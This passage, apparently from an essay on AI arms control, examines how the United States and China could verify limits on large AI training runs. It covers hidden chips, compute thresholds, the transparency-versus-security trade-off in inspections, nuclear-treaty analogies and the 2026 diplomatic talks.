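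Later work suggests that a single rate of progress may be misleading. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) attributes most of the historical gain to improvements that help mainly in very large training runs, and finds much slower progress for small models. That would be good news for inspectors, since a cheater with a few hundred chips would benefit less than the table implies. But AI systems that help with research could make progress faster than it was before 2023.

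At the central estimate, a hidden site would need only about one megawatt after two years, far below what satellites can reliably detect. The 5,000 chips' worth of work that a large data centre could hide in its accounts would finish the run in about 64 days instead of 580. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as the threshold falls, finding hidden sites becomes impossible first, while monitoring declared sites and new chips remains feasible. Even this conclusion may be too optimistic, because they assume that inspectors could shut down a declared site if all else failed, and they leave out consumer chips.

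Hidden chips are in one way worse than hidden missiles. Missiles become less reliable without test flights, but chips, until they wear out, can produce more capable models as training methods improve.

The warning time shrinks as well. At the start of the treaty, a government with 10,000 hidden chips would need about ten months for the forbidden run. Two years later, it would need about one month. Warning time also shrinks in the model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), where two countries pause frontier development but keep adding computing power. Each year, a secret project could catch up with the frozen frontier faster, leaving the other side less time to respond. In this model, halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to about month 32, but the exact month depends on the model's assumptions and deserves little weight.

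The parties could lower the limit every year to keep pace, but it would then cover more and more ordinary users. Baker and colleagues doubt that any system could keep a given capability out of reach indefinitely. They see verification as a way to gain time for defences, and suggest that limits on chip production and large research experiments could extend that time. A draft agreement from 2025 would restrict some AI research, since efficiency gains come from research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how governments could check compliance with such restrictions, and notes that researchers still need chips to test their ideas and that few people can advance the frontier. It leaves open which research to prohibit, which would surely be one of the hardest questions to negotiate.

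### What a chip count misses

Even with a perfect inventory, inspectors who ignore small data centres might miss a large training run, because developers can split the training of one model between several sites. Methods for doing so are improving. Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer to track chips rather than buildings, and think governments may have to monitor fairly small sites, which would make the system more expensive and more intrusive.

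A model can also become more capable after the main training run. Developers can train it further on particular skills, give it tools, or let it use more computation on each question. A treaty that counts only the operations in that run would miss these gains, much as launcher counts missed the extra warheads on MIRVed missiles. Scher and Thiergart expect a good deal of the future danger to come from these later stages. Covering those stages too would bring a much larger share of the world's ordinary computing under the treaty.

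Copied weights are perhaps the most difficult case, and nuclear treaties never covered a weapon that someone could duplicate in an afternoon. A country that steals a finished model, or downloads a published one, avoids the cost of training it. Running a few copies takes so few chips that the activity would fall within the margin of error of most of the six layers. The best available answer is to keep the weights from leaving a secure data centre and to watch that data centre closely, but this cannot help with models that are already public.

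### Is there anything physical to measure?

Fujimoto and Benz argued in June 2026 that AI has no equivalent of the physical measurements that made missile treaties verifiable. Trained experts could check those measurements against objective standards, but no comparable method can detect in advance whether an AI system will do harm. Researchers are trying to infer a model's intentions from its internal workings, but experts do not yet agree on what these inferences prove.

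The obvious reply is that computation is physical. Ansari gives the standard argument that computing power is detectable because it needs buildings and electricity, excludable because governments can deny others the chips, and quantifiable because operations can be counted. Fujimoto and Benz accept much of this. Later in the same paper, they call computing power a "quantifiable and verifiable metric" and propose monitoring it in military AI.

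The two sides are mostly talking about different things, because inspectors can measure how much computation went into a model but cannot yet measure what the model will do. Fujimoto and Benz hold AI to a stricter standard than missile verification ever met. Arms control has nearly always measured a visible proxy for the danger. For example, a neutron detector could show that a canister held an SS-25, but not whether anyone would fire it.

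Their objection is stronger if it is about how well computation indicates danger. Training with 10²⁶ operations produces a more capable model every year, whereas the count of ten warheads on an SS-18 kept the same meaning. Tests of the finished model would measure the danger more directly, but Scher and Thiergart describe the science of such tests as still in its early stages. A treaty could therefore rest on measuring computation, provided that the parties kept revising their estimate of how dangerous a model a given amount could produce.

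Fujimoto and Benz suspect that computing power and danger are more closely linked in military AI than elsewhere, and they call for research on the question. But Baker and colleagues note that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military uses. A program that guides a drone, for example, may need so few chips that no inventory would detect them.

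## Whether AI rivals would accept such verification

A government may refuse inspectors because it is cheating, or because it doesn't want a rival looking around even though it is keeping its promises. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that the second reason has blocked a large share of possible agreements. Rivals who arm against each other usually end up with a balance of power that they could have agreed on for less money. The standard explanation for why they arm instead is that each fears secret cheating. But a government can remove that fear by letting the other side look wherever it likes, so Coe and Vaynman ask why governments so seldom do.

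### The least a rival must see and the most it may see

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state could secretly build a weapon while another monitors the first. Under a deal, the first state promises not to build the weapon, and the second gives it better terms in their other disputes. The transparency requirement is that the monitoring state must see enough to deter cheating. The security requirement is that it must not learn so much that it would rather use the information to attack or arm more effectively than keep the deal.

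Leaving out a small discount for delay, cheating is a bad bet if:

(s + d × (1 − s)) × R ≥ s × G − c

Here s is the chance that one period of secret work produces the weapon, and d is the chance that the watcher detects the work if it has not produced the weapon. R is the most the deal can offer the first state for complying, G is what that state would gain from the weapon, and c is the cost of the work. The left side is the expected loss from cheating, and the right side is the expected gain.

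Suppose s is 10 per cent, R is 30, G is 100 and c is 1. Cheating then stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection reaches about 22 per cent. If the weapon is worth 200 instead of 100, the chance has to reach about 59 per cent. Suppose also that the first state can safely give inspectors at most a 40 per cent chance of detecting the work. For the weaker weapon, the two states could agree on any chance between 22 and 40 per cent. For the stronger one, the watcher needs at least 59 per cent and the other state can safely allow only 40, so there is no deal, even though both would gain from one. The numbers are invented, and in the full model they depend on one another, but the problem can arise even when neither side is dishonest.

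Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspections revealed nothing except compliance, some deal would always be possible, however dangerous the weapon. With perfect monitoring, a country would learn of cheating at once and could respond as fast as it would have without a deal, so it would lose nothing by signing. This is less reassuring for AI, because a country whose companies had stopped large training runs for three years might well respond more slowly than one whose companies had carried on.

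Their clearest case is Iraq after 1991. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The United States was supporting attempts to overthrow Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Saddam's palaces were big enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them, and the office that concealed the weapons programmes also guarded him. Washington took his obstruction as a sign of guilt.

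Between the world wars, the naval powers limited battleships but failed to limit armies or aircraft. Battleships took years to build, mostly in the open, so spies could count them. Limits on armies and aircraft would have needed inspectors, and Britain feared they would discover how few supplies it had. It worried partly about France, which relied on a British guarantee against German attack. The First Lord of the Admiralty did not want the French to see the "bareness of the cupboard".

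The trade-off can also ease without any change in the weapons. During the second round of INF talks, Soviet political leaders concluded that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. Coe and Vaynman say that both sides came to see the trade-off as mild, and a treaty followed. This makes the theory somewhat hard to test, since anyone can call the trade-off mild after a deal and severe after a failure. Coe and Vaynman try to avoid this problem by relying on what officials said during the talks. That helps, but officials may also cite secrecy when they dislike a treaty for other reasons.

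### A rule on large training runs

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies this reasoning to a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China. Each country would declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation on covered chips, and an undeclared or unmonitored run above that threshold would be a violation. AI companies, cloud providers and other operators of large clusters would keep tamper-evident records under national law. A jointly run secretariat would receive narrow extracts, compare them with chip inventories, and request managed access if something looked wrong.

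Under the agreement, each country could train models as large as it liked, and the other would get a warning. Countries would be promising less than under a ban, and they should gain less by breaking that promise. Coe and Vaynman similarly argue that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few hidden bombs would matter less. However, the INF Treaty's total ban was easier to police than a limit would have been, because any missile found was a violation.

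Rivals would find such verification hard to accept because inspectors would learn more than whether a country was complying. The same cluster may serve commercial products, permitted research, intelligence analysis and military programmes. To confirm the size of a training run, a monitor might want to know how many chips there are, how they are connected and how busy they are. The monitor could then work out how quickly the country can mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are, and how a leading company organises its most valuable work.

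Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be safer in an open society, where civilian firms own the sites and the press already reports on them. American AI companies fit this description better than Chinese ones, but less well than they used to. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, in Homeland Security News Wire, repeats a report that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency to work on offensive cyber operations.

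Beijing would have its own worries. Washington could probably use a full chip inventory to learn which chips had reached China despite American export controls, and so how to tighten them. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, also notes that China treats AI partly as a matter of regime and party security. Inspections of a data centre that both trains models and helps the police watch citizens would present a milder version of the problem Saddam had with inspections of his palaces.

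A neutral inspectorate could in principle help by reporting only whether each side was complying. Both governments would have to believe that it was impartial and that the other side's spies had not infiltrated it. The second is hard to believe after Iraq, where US intelligence used UN weapons inspections to spy on the Iraqi government.

### Three warnings

Daley draws three warnings from research on arms control, including Coe and Vaynman's trade-off. He adds a design rule he calls "filterability", under which the system should separate the evidence of compliance from everything else and let the host check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on, because a promise by inspectors to ignore what they should not see is too weak. Some technical proposals aim for filterability through sealed meters and confidential computing, but Daley says whether any of them would work against a hostile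 state is still conjecture.

His second warning is that better monitoring can also make spying easier. Over a year, even a list of training runs may reveal how often a laboratory runs large experiments, and gaps in the record may reveal how often the chips break down. An analyst can combine such data with satellite images, job advertisements and power use, and can store it until better software is available. The host therefore has to guess what a rival might infer in five years, with tools that don't exist yet.

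Daley's claim is compatible with Coe and Vaynman's view that advances in sensing make agreements easier, though the two seem to conflict. Coe and Vaynman mean sensors such as satellites, which a government can use without the other's help and which can make inspections unnecessary. Daley means software that draws conclusions from data the host has agreed to hand over. Better sensors should help an AI agreement, but better software of this kind may make the host more reluctant to sign it.

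The third warning, from Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, is that politicians decide how much risk is tolerable, as they did in the 1963 dispute over whether to have three inspections or seven. When the two sides argued about tests hidden in underground cavities, opponents of a ban made the assumptions most favourable to a cheater and treated any remaining chance of cheating as reason to reject the ban, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to hide a test this way. An AI agreement would invite the same argument, and anyone who wanted to kill it could always describe another way to cheat. Politicians would have to decide how large a hidden run the system must be able to detect, how soon it must do so, and how to count a run spread over three companies.

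Each of these problems can make the others worse. A government that fears spying restricts the data it provides, and the other side becomes less certain that it is complying. Domestic opponents point to the uncertainty and demand a higher standard, which requires more intrusive monitoring and revives the fear of spying. Rapid progress in AI speeds up this cycle because it improves both spying and evasion.

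The loop is plausible, but nobody has observed it in AI. In the INF talks the opposite happened, and Washington lowered its demands rather than open its own factories to Soviet inspectors. Reciprocity can evidently restrain the side asking for more access. It might work less well if one side had much more to hide, or if the people making the demands wanted the talks to fail.

Daley suggests joint technical tests before the two governments commit to positions. An international group of seismologists spent two decades testing methods that later went into the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty's monitoring system. AI negotiators could not wait that long, so he proposes short rounds of testing, perhaps unofficial at first. He also wants a trusted panel to estimate how likely particular evasions are to succeed, so that opponents could not reopen every technical question each time an agreement came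 close. The panel would have to persuade both governments that it was honest, which is much the same problem as finding a neutral inspectorate.

### How far the nuclear analogy goes

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of such comparisons point out that a nuclear weapon is a narrow military device, while AI is a general-purpose technology that is hard to detect, changes fast and comes largely from private companies. Hatz replies that many of them do not depend on close similarity. Nuclear history supplies concepts for describing a rivalry, examples of what failed, and evidence that governments once seriously discussed radical proposals. It is also useful to learn that a nuclear policy would not work for AI.

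The reply is fair, but it is only a reason to study the Baruch Plan. It gives no reason to expect that inspections that worked for missiles will work for data centres. Whether they will depends on the particular differences between the two.

Whether AI rivals would accept verification depends partly on whether they accept parity. Several nuclear agreements rested on the belief that neither side could gain a decisive lead. ChinaTalk's *Cold War Lessons for AI Dialogue* observes that serious negotiation began only when the Soviet Union approached parity. In AI, either government may hope to win outright. Daley accepts that his declaration rule would then fail, because the leader would be giving a warning that mainly helped its rival.

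Suppose the leader values a lasting monopoly at 100 and a warning of the other side's large training runs at 10, and thinks monitoring would prevent the monopoly. It should sign only if it puts the chance of a lasting monopoly below 10 per cent. People who disagree about US–China agreements are often disagreeing about that probability. China Books Review's *Before parity* calls the American lead probably temporary, and reports that Anthropic's founder expected others to match the company's Mythos model within six to twelve months. But if AI systems start to improve themselves, a six-month lead might be decisive, though nobody has good evidence on this yet.

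Arms control never strictly required parity, though. The United States was far ahead in nuclear weapons when it signed the test ban of 1963. Maurer (2018) argues in *The Purposes of Arms Control* that successful agreements have served several aims at once, including disarmament, stability and advantage. START I, for example, protected some American advantages. The country ahead in AI might sign an agreement that preserved part of its lead, but its rival would also have to accept it. The Soviet Union refused the Baruch Plan partly because it seemed designed to keep the United States ahead.

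Governments can require private AI companies to open their records if they are willing to pass the necessary laws. Chemical companies are also private, and inspectors have visited thousands of their plants. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) warn in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, however, that AI laboratories can change global security faster than governments can write rules. Secrecy is a harder problem than private ownership, because an AI company's trade secrets may also be national-security secrets, which is seldom the case for chemical companies.

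The speed of AI development is a more serious difference. ChinaTalk estimates that a new capability took about a decade to reach the battlefield in the Cold War, while new AI capabilities arrive every few months. START took nine years to negotiate. If training efficiency improved threefold a year for nine years, a model that needed 10²⁶ operations when the talks opened would need about 1/20,000 as many when the leaders signed. That rate may well not last, but even four and a half years of it would make a fixed threshold useless. Arms-control treaties have usually tried to settle the numbers in advance, but an AI agreement would need a simple first version and a body with the power to revise it.

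The number of parties also matters, because a real system would depend on the other countries that make chips or host data centres. Perkovich argues in *No Losers* that contests among several powers helped to undo nuclear arms control, along with new technologies and domestic politics that punishes compromise. Britain's trouble with France suggests that an inspection report that reassures a rival may alarm an ally.

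A paper published by the National Institute for Public Policy, an American research group, makes the most sweeping objection, calling the whole approach a category error. It argues that arms control counts and caps weapons, while AI is a general capability whose development depends on chips, energy and talent, and that arms control never developed methods for handling such inputs. This overlooks nuclear safeguards, which count uranium and plutonium, both inputs with civilian uses. The stronger version of the objection is that computation has thousands of uses, far more than uranium. The Center for a New American Security (2022) concluded more narrowly that a ban on all military AI was probably infeasible but that governments might still prohibit particular uses.

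### What the two governments have said

American and Chinese officials held formal talks on AI in May 2024 and then none for two years. In November 2024 the two governments agreed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Xiao (2026) reports in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start a new dialogue when they met in Beijing in May 2026. Xiao, who works at a security institute at Tsinghua University, argues for practical cooperation alongside competition.

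Some of the pressure came from the companies. In June, Anthropic wrote that slowing AI development would "likely be a good thing" if it could be done effectively. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry and cooperation between governments to set the pace. The Center for American Progress, writing before that month's summit, noted that the promises had produced no formal pause. It doubted that important groups would take up the idea until either the American or the Chinese government treated it as at least possible. Laboratories also compete within each country, so a company that slowed down alone could lose to a domestic rival.

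David Sacks, a leading adviser to Trump on AI, said that China had already rejected a slowdown and that "we don't have trust and we can't verify" (Associated Press, *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation*, 2026). He was right that nobody could verify China's promises in September 2026, because no verification system existed, but his claim was too strong as a statement of what is possible. Inspectors could count the chips in declared data centres within a year or two if both governments let them in. By contrast, Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes could work without trust, though neither government has offered enforceable brakes.

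A few days before Xi's visit to Washington in September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents affecting national security. After the summit, the White House announced a channel for incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", whose next meeting was due by November. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to report.

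Lonergan classes the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that help rivals communicate and avoid a war that neither wants. She argues that they are not arms control, because they do not limit either country's AI and come with no verification or enforcement. As an example of the danger they address, she cites a false, AI-generated intelligence report that nearly "started a war" between the two countries in the spring of 2026.

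Such measures had a respectable record during the Cold War. Lonergan recalls that Washington used the 1963 hotline to reach Moscow during the Middle Eastern wars of 1967 and 1973. In 1987 the two governments added Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which later carried many of the notifications that the INF and START treaties required. So a channel built for emergencies can become part of a verification system, though in that case it took a quarter of a century. But voluntary measures are easy to abandon. In 2023 Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under a European agreement of this kind.

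After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks mentions the agreement, and it quotes no Chinese official confirming it. The promise would go further than the 2024 one, which covered only nuclear weapons, but there is much less evidence for it.

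A pledge to keep weapons under human control would be nearly impossible to verify. A drone that waits for a human order may be identical to one that does not, apart from a software setting. Even if a government kept its word, the pledge might add little safety. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. An officer who approved every recommendation within two seconds would have only formal control.

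At the same summit Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology. For now, then, Washington would not accept inspectors. Beijing has not had to decide, because nobody has made a serious proposal. Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* finds that a change of leaders or unrest at home can open the way to agreements between adversaries, including some with intensive verification. If this is right, the two governments' current positions are a poor guide to what either would accept in five years.

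### Bargaining with a different opponent

In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written before one of the year's summits, McGuire predicted that Beijing would not negotiate in good faith on AI safety, and recommended a narrow dialogue combined with maximum pressure through export controls. Readers of the American memoirs of SALT may agree, and may expect Chinese delegations to stall, repeat themselves and hold back concessions until the last night.

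The memoirs are weak evidence for that. They describe Soviet officials, who worked for institutions that China does not have, and national character did not explain even Soviet conduct very well. Many of the habits were also ordinary bargaining. If a delegation that wants a deal is as likely to repeat itself as one that doesn't, then repetition is not evidence of whether it wants one.

China's own record is better evidence, and it is mixed. China has accepted hundreds of inspections of its chemical industry but has refused to discuss limits on its nuclear forces. *Before parity* also argues that China's record of cyber-espionage makes trust on AI hard to establish. This record does not settle how China would treat a rule on training runs.

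The lessons that carry over best are about bargaining with any opponent, and one of them is to define terms early. The two governments have not settled on a name for the subject. The White House says they agreed to call it "super intelligence", while the Chinese account of the September summit uses "AI". They would also have to decide what an incident is, and whether a model trained in four stages by two companies counts as one run or several. SALT I suffered because it never defined a "heavy" missile. Exact definitions have a drawback too, since a company can stop just below a threshold, but a commission can correct a threshold more easily than it can settle what a word was supposed to mean. The Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua reports that Chinese and American experts already work on terminology in unofficial meetings.

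Another lesson is to keep talking through deadlock, so that experienced people are available when the politics change. The two-year gap in talks after May 2024 was a bad start. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends frequent contact between technical experts in the two governments, leaving red lines for later. The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* supports talks but opposes signing an agreement. It cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, after which the other powers spent years designing navies around limits that Japan then abandoned. Coe and Vaynman count the naval treaties as a partial success because they held down spending on large warships for over a decade. Both descriptions are accurate. Japan openly gave notice in 1934, so better monitoring would not have helped. The other powers had not prepared well enough for what to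 do next.

The last is to set up a commission before the first dispute. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing body modelled partly on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea. They think such talks last when the meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides get something practical from them. The model has a weakness, since China cancelled the maritime meetings in 2022 after the Speaker of the US House visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until 2024.

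Even an unreliable commission would be useful if Daley's rule ever came into force. Suppose a satellite showed a declared data centre running at full power for six weeks when its owner had reported no large run. The cause might be a forbidden run, a weather model or a faulty cooling system. The other side could ask about it privately through the commission, and the owner could show a sample of its records. Without a commission, officials would have to ignore the image or make a public accusation, and an accusation would make it much harder for the accused government to open the building.
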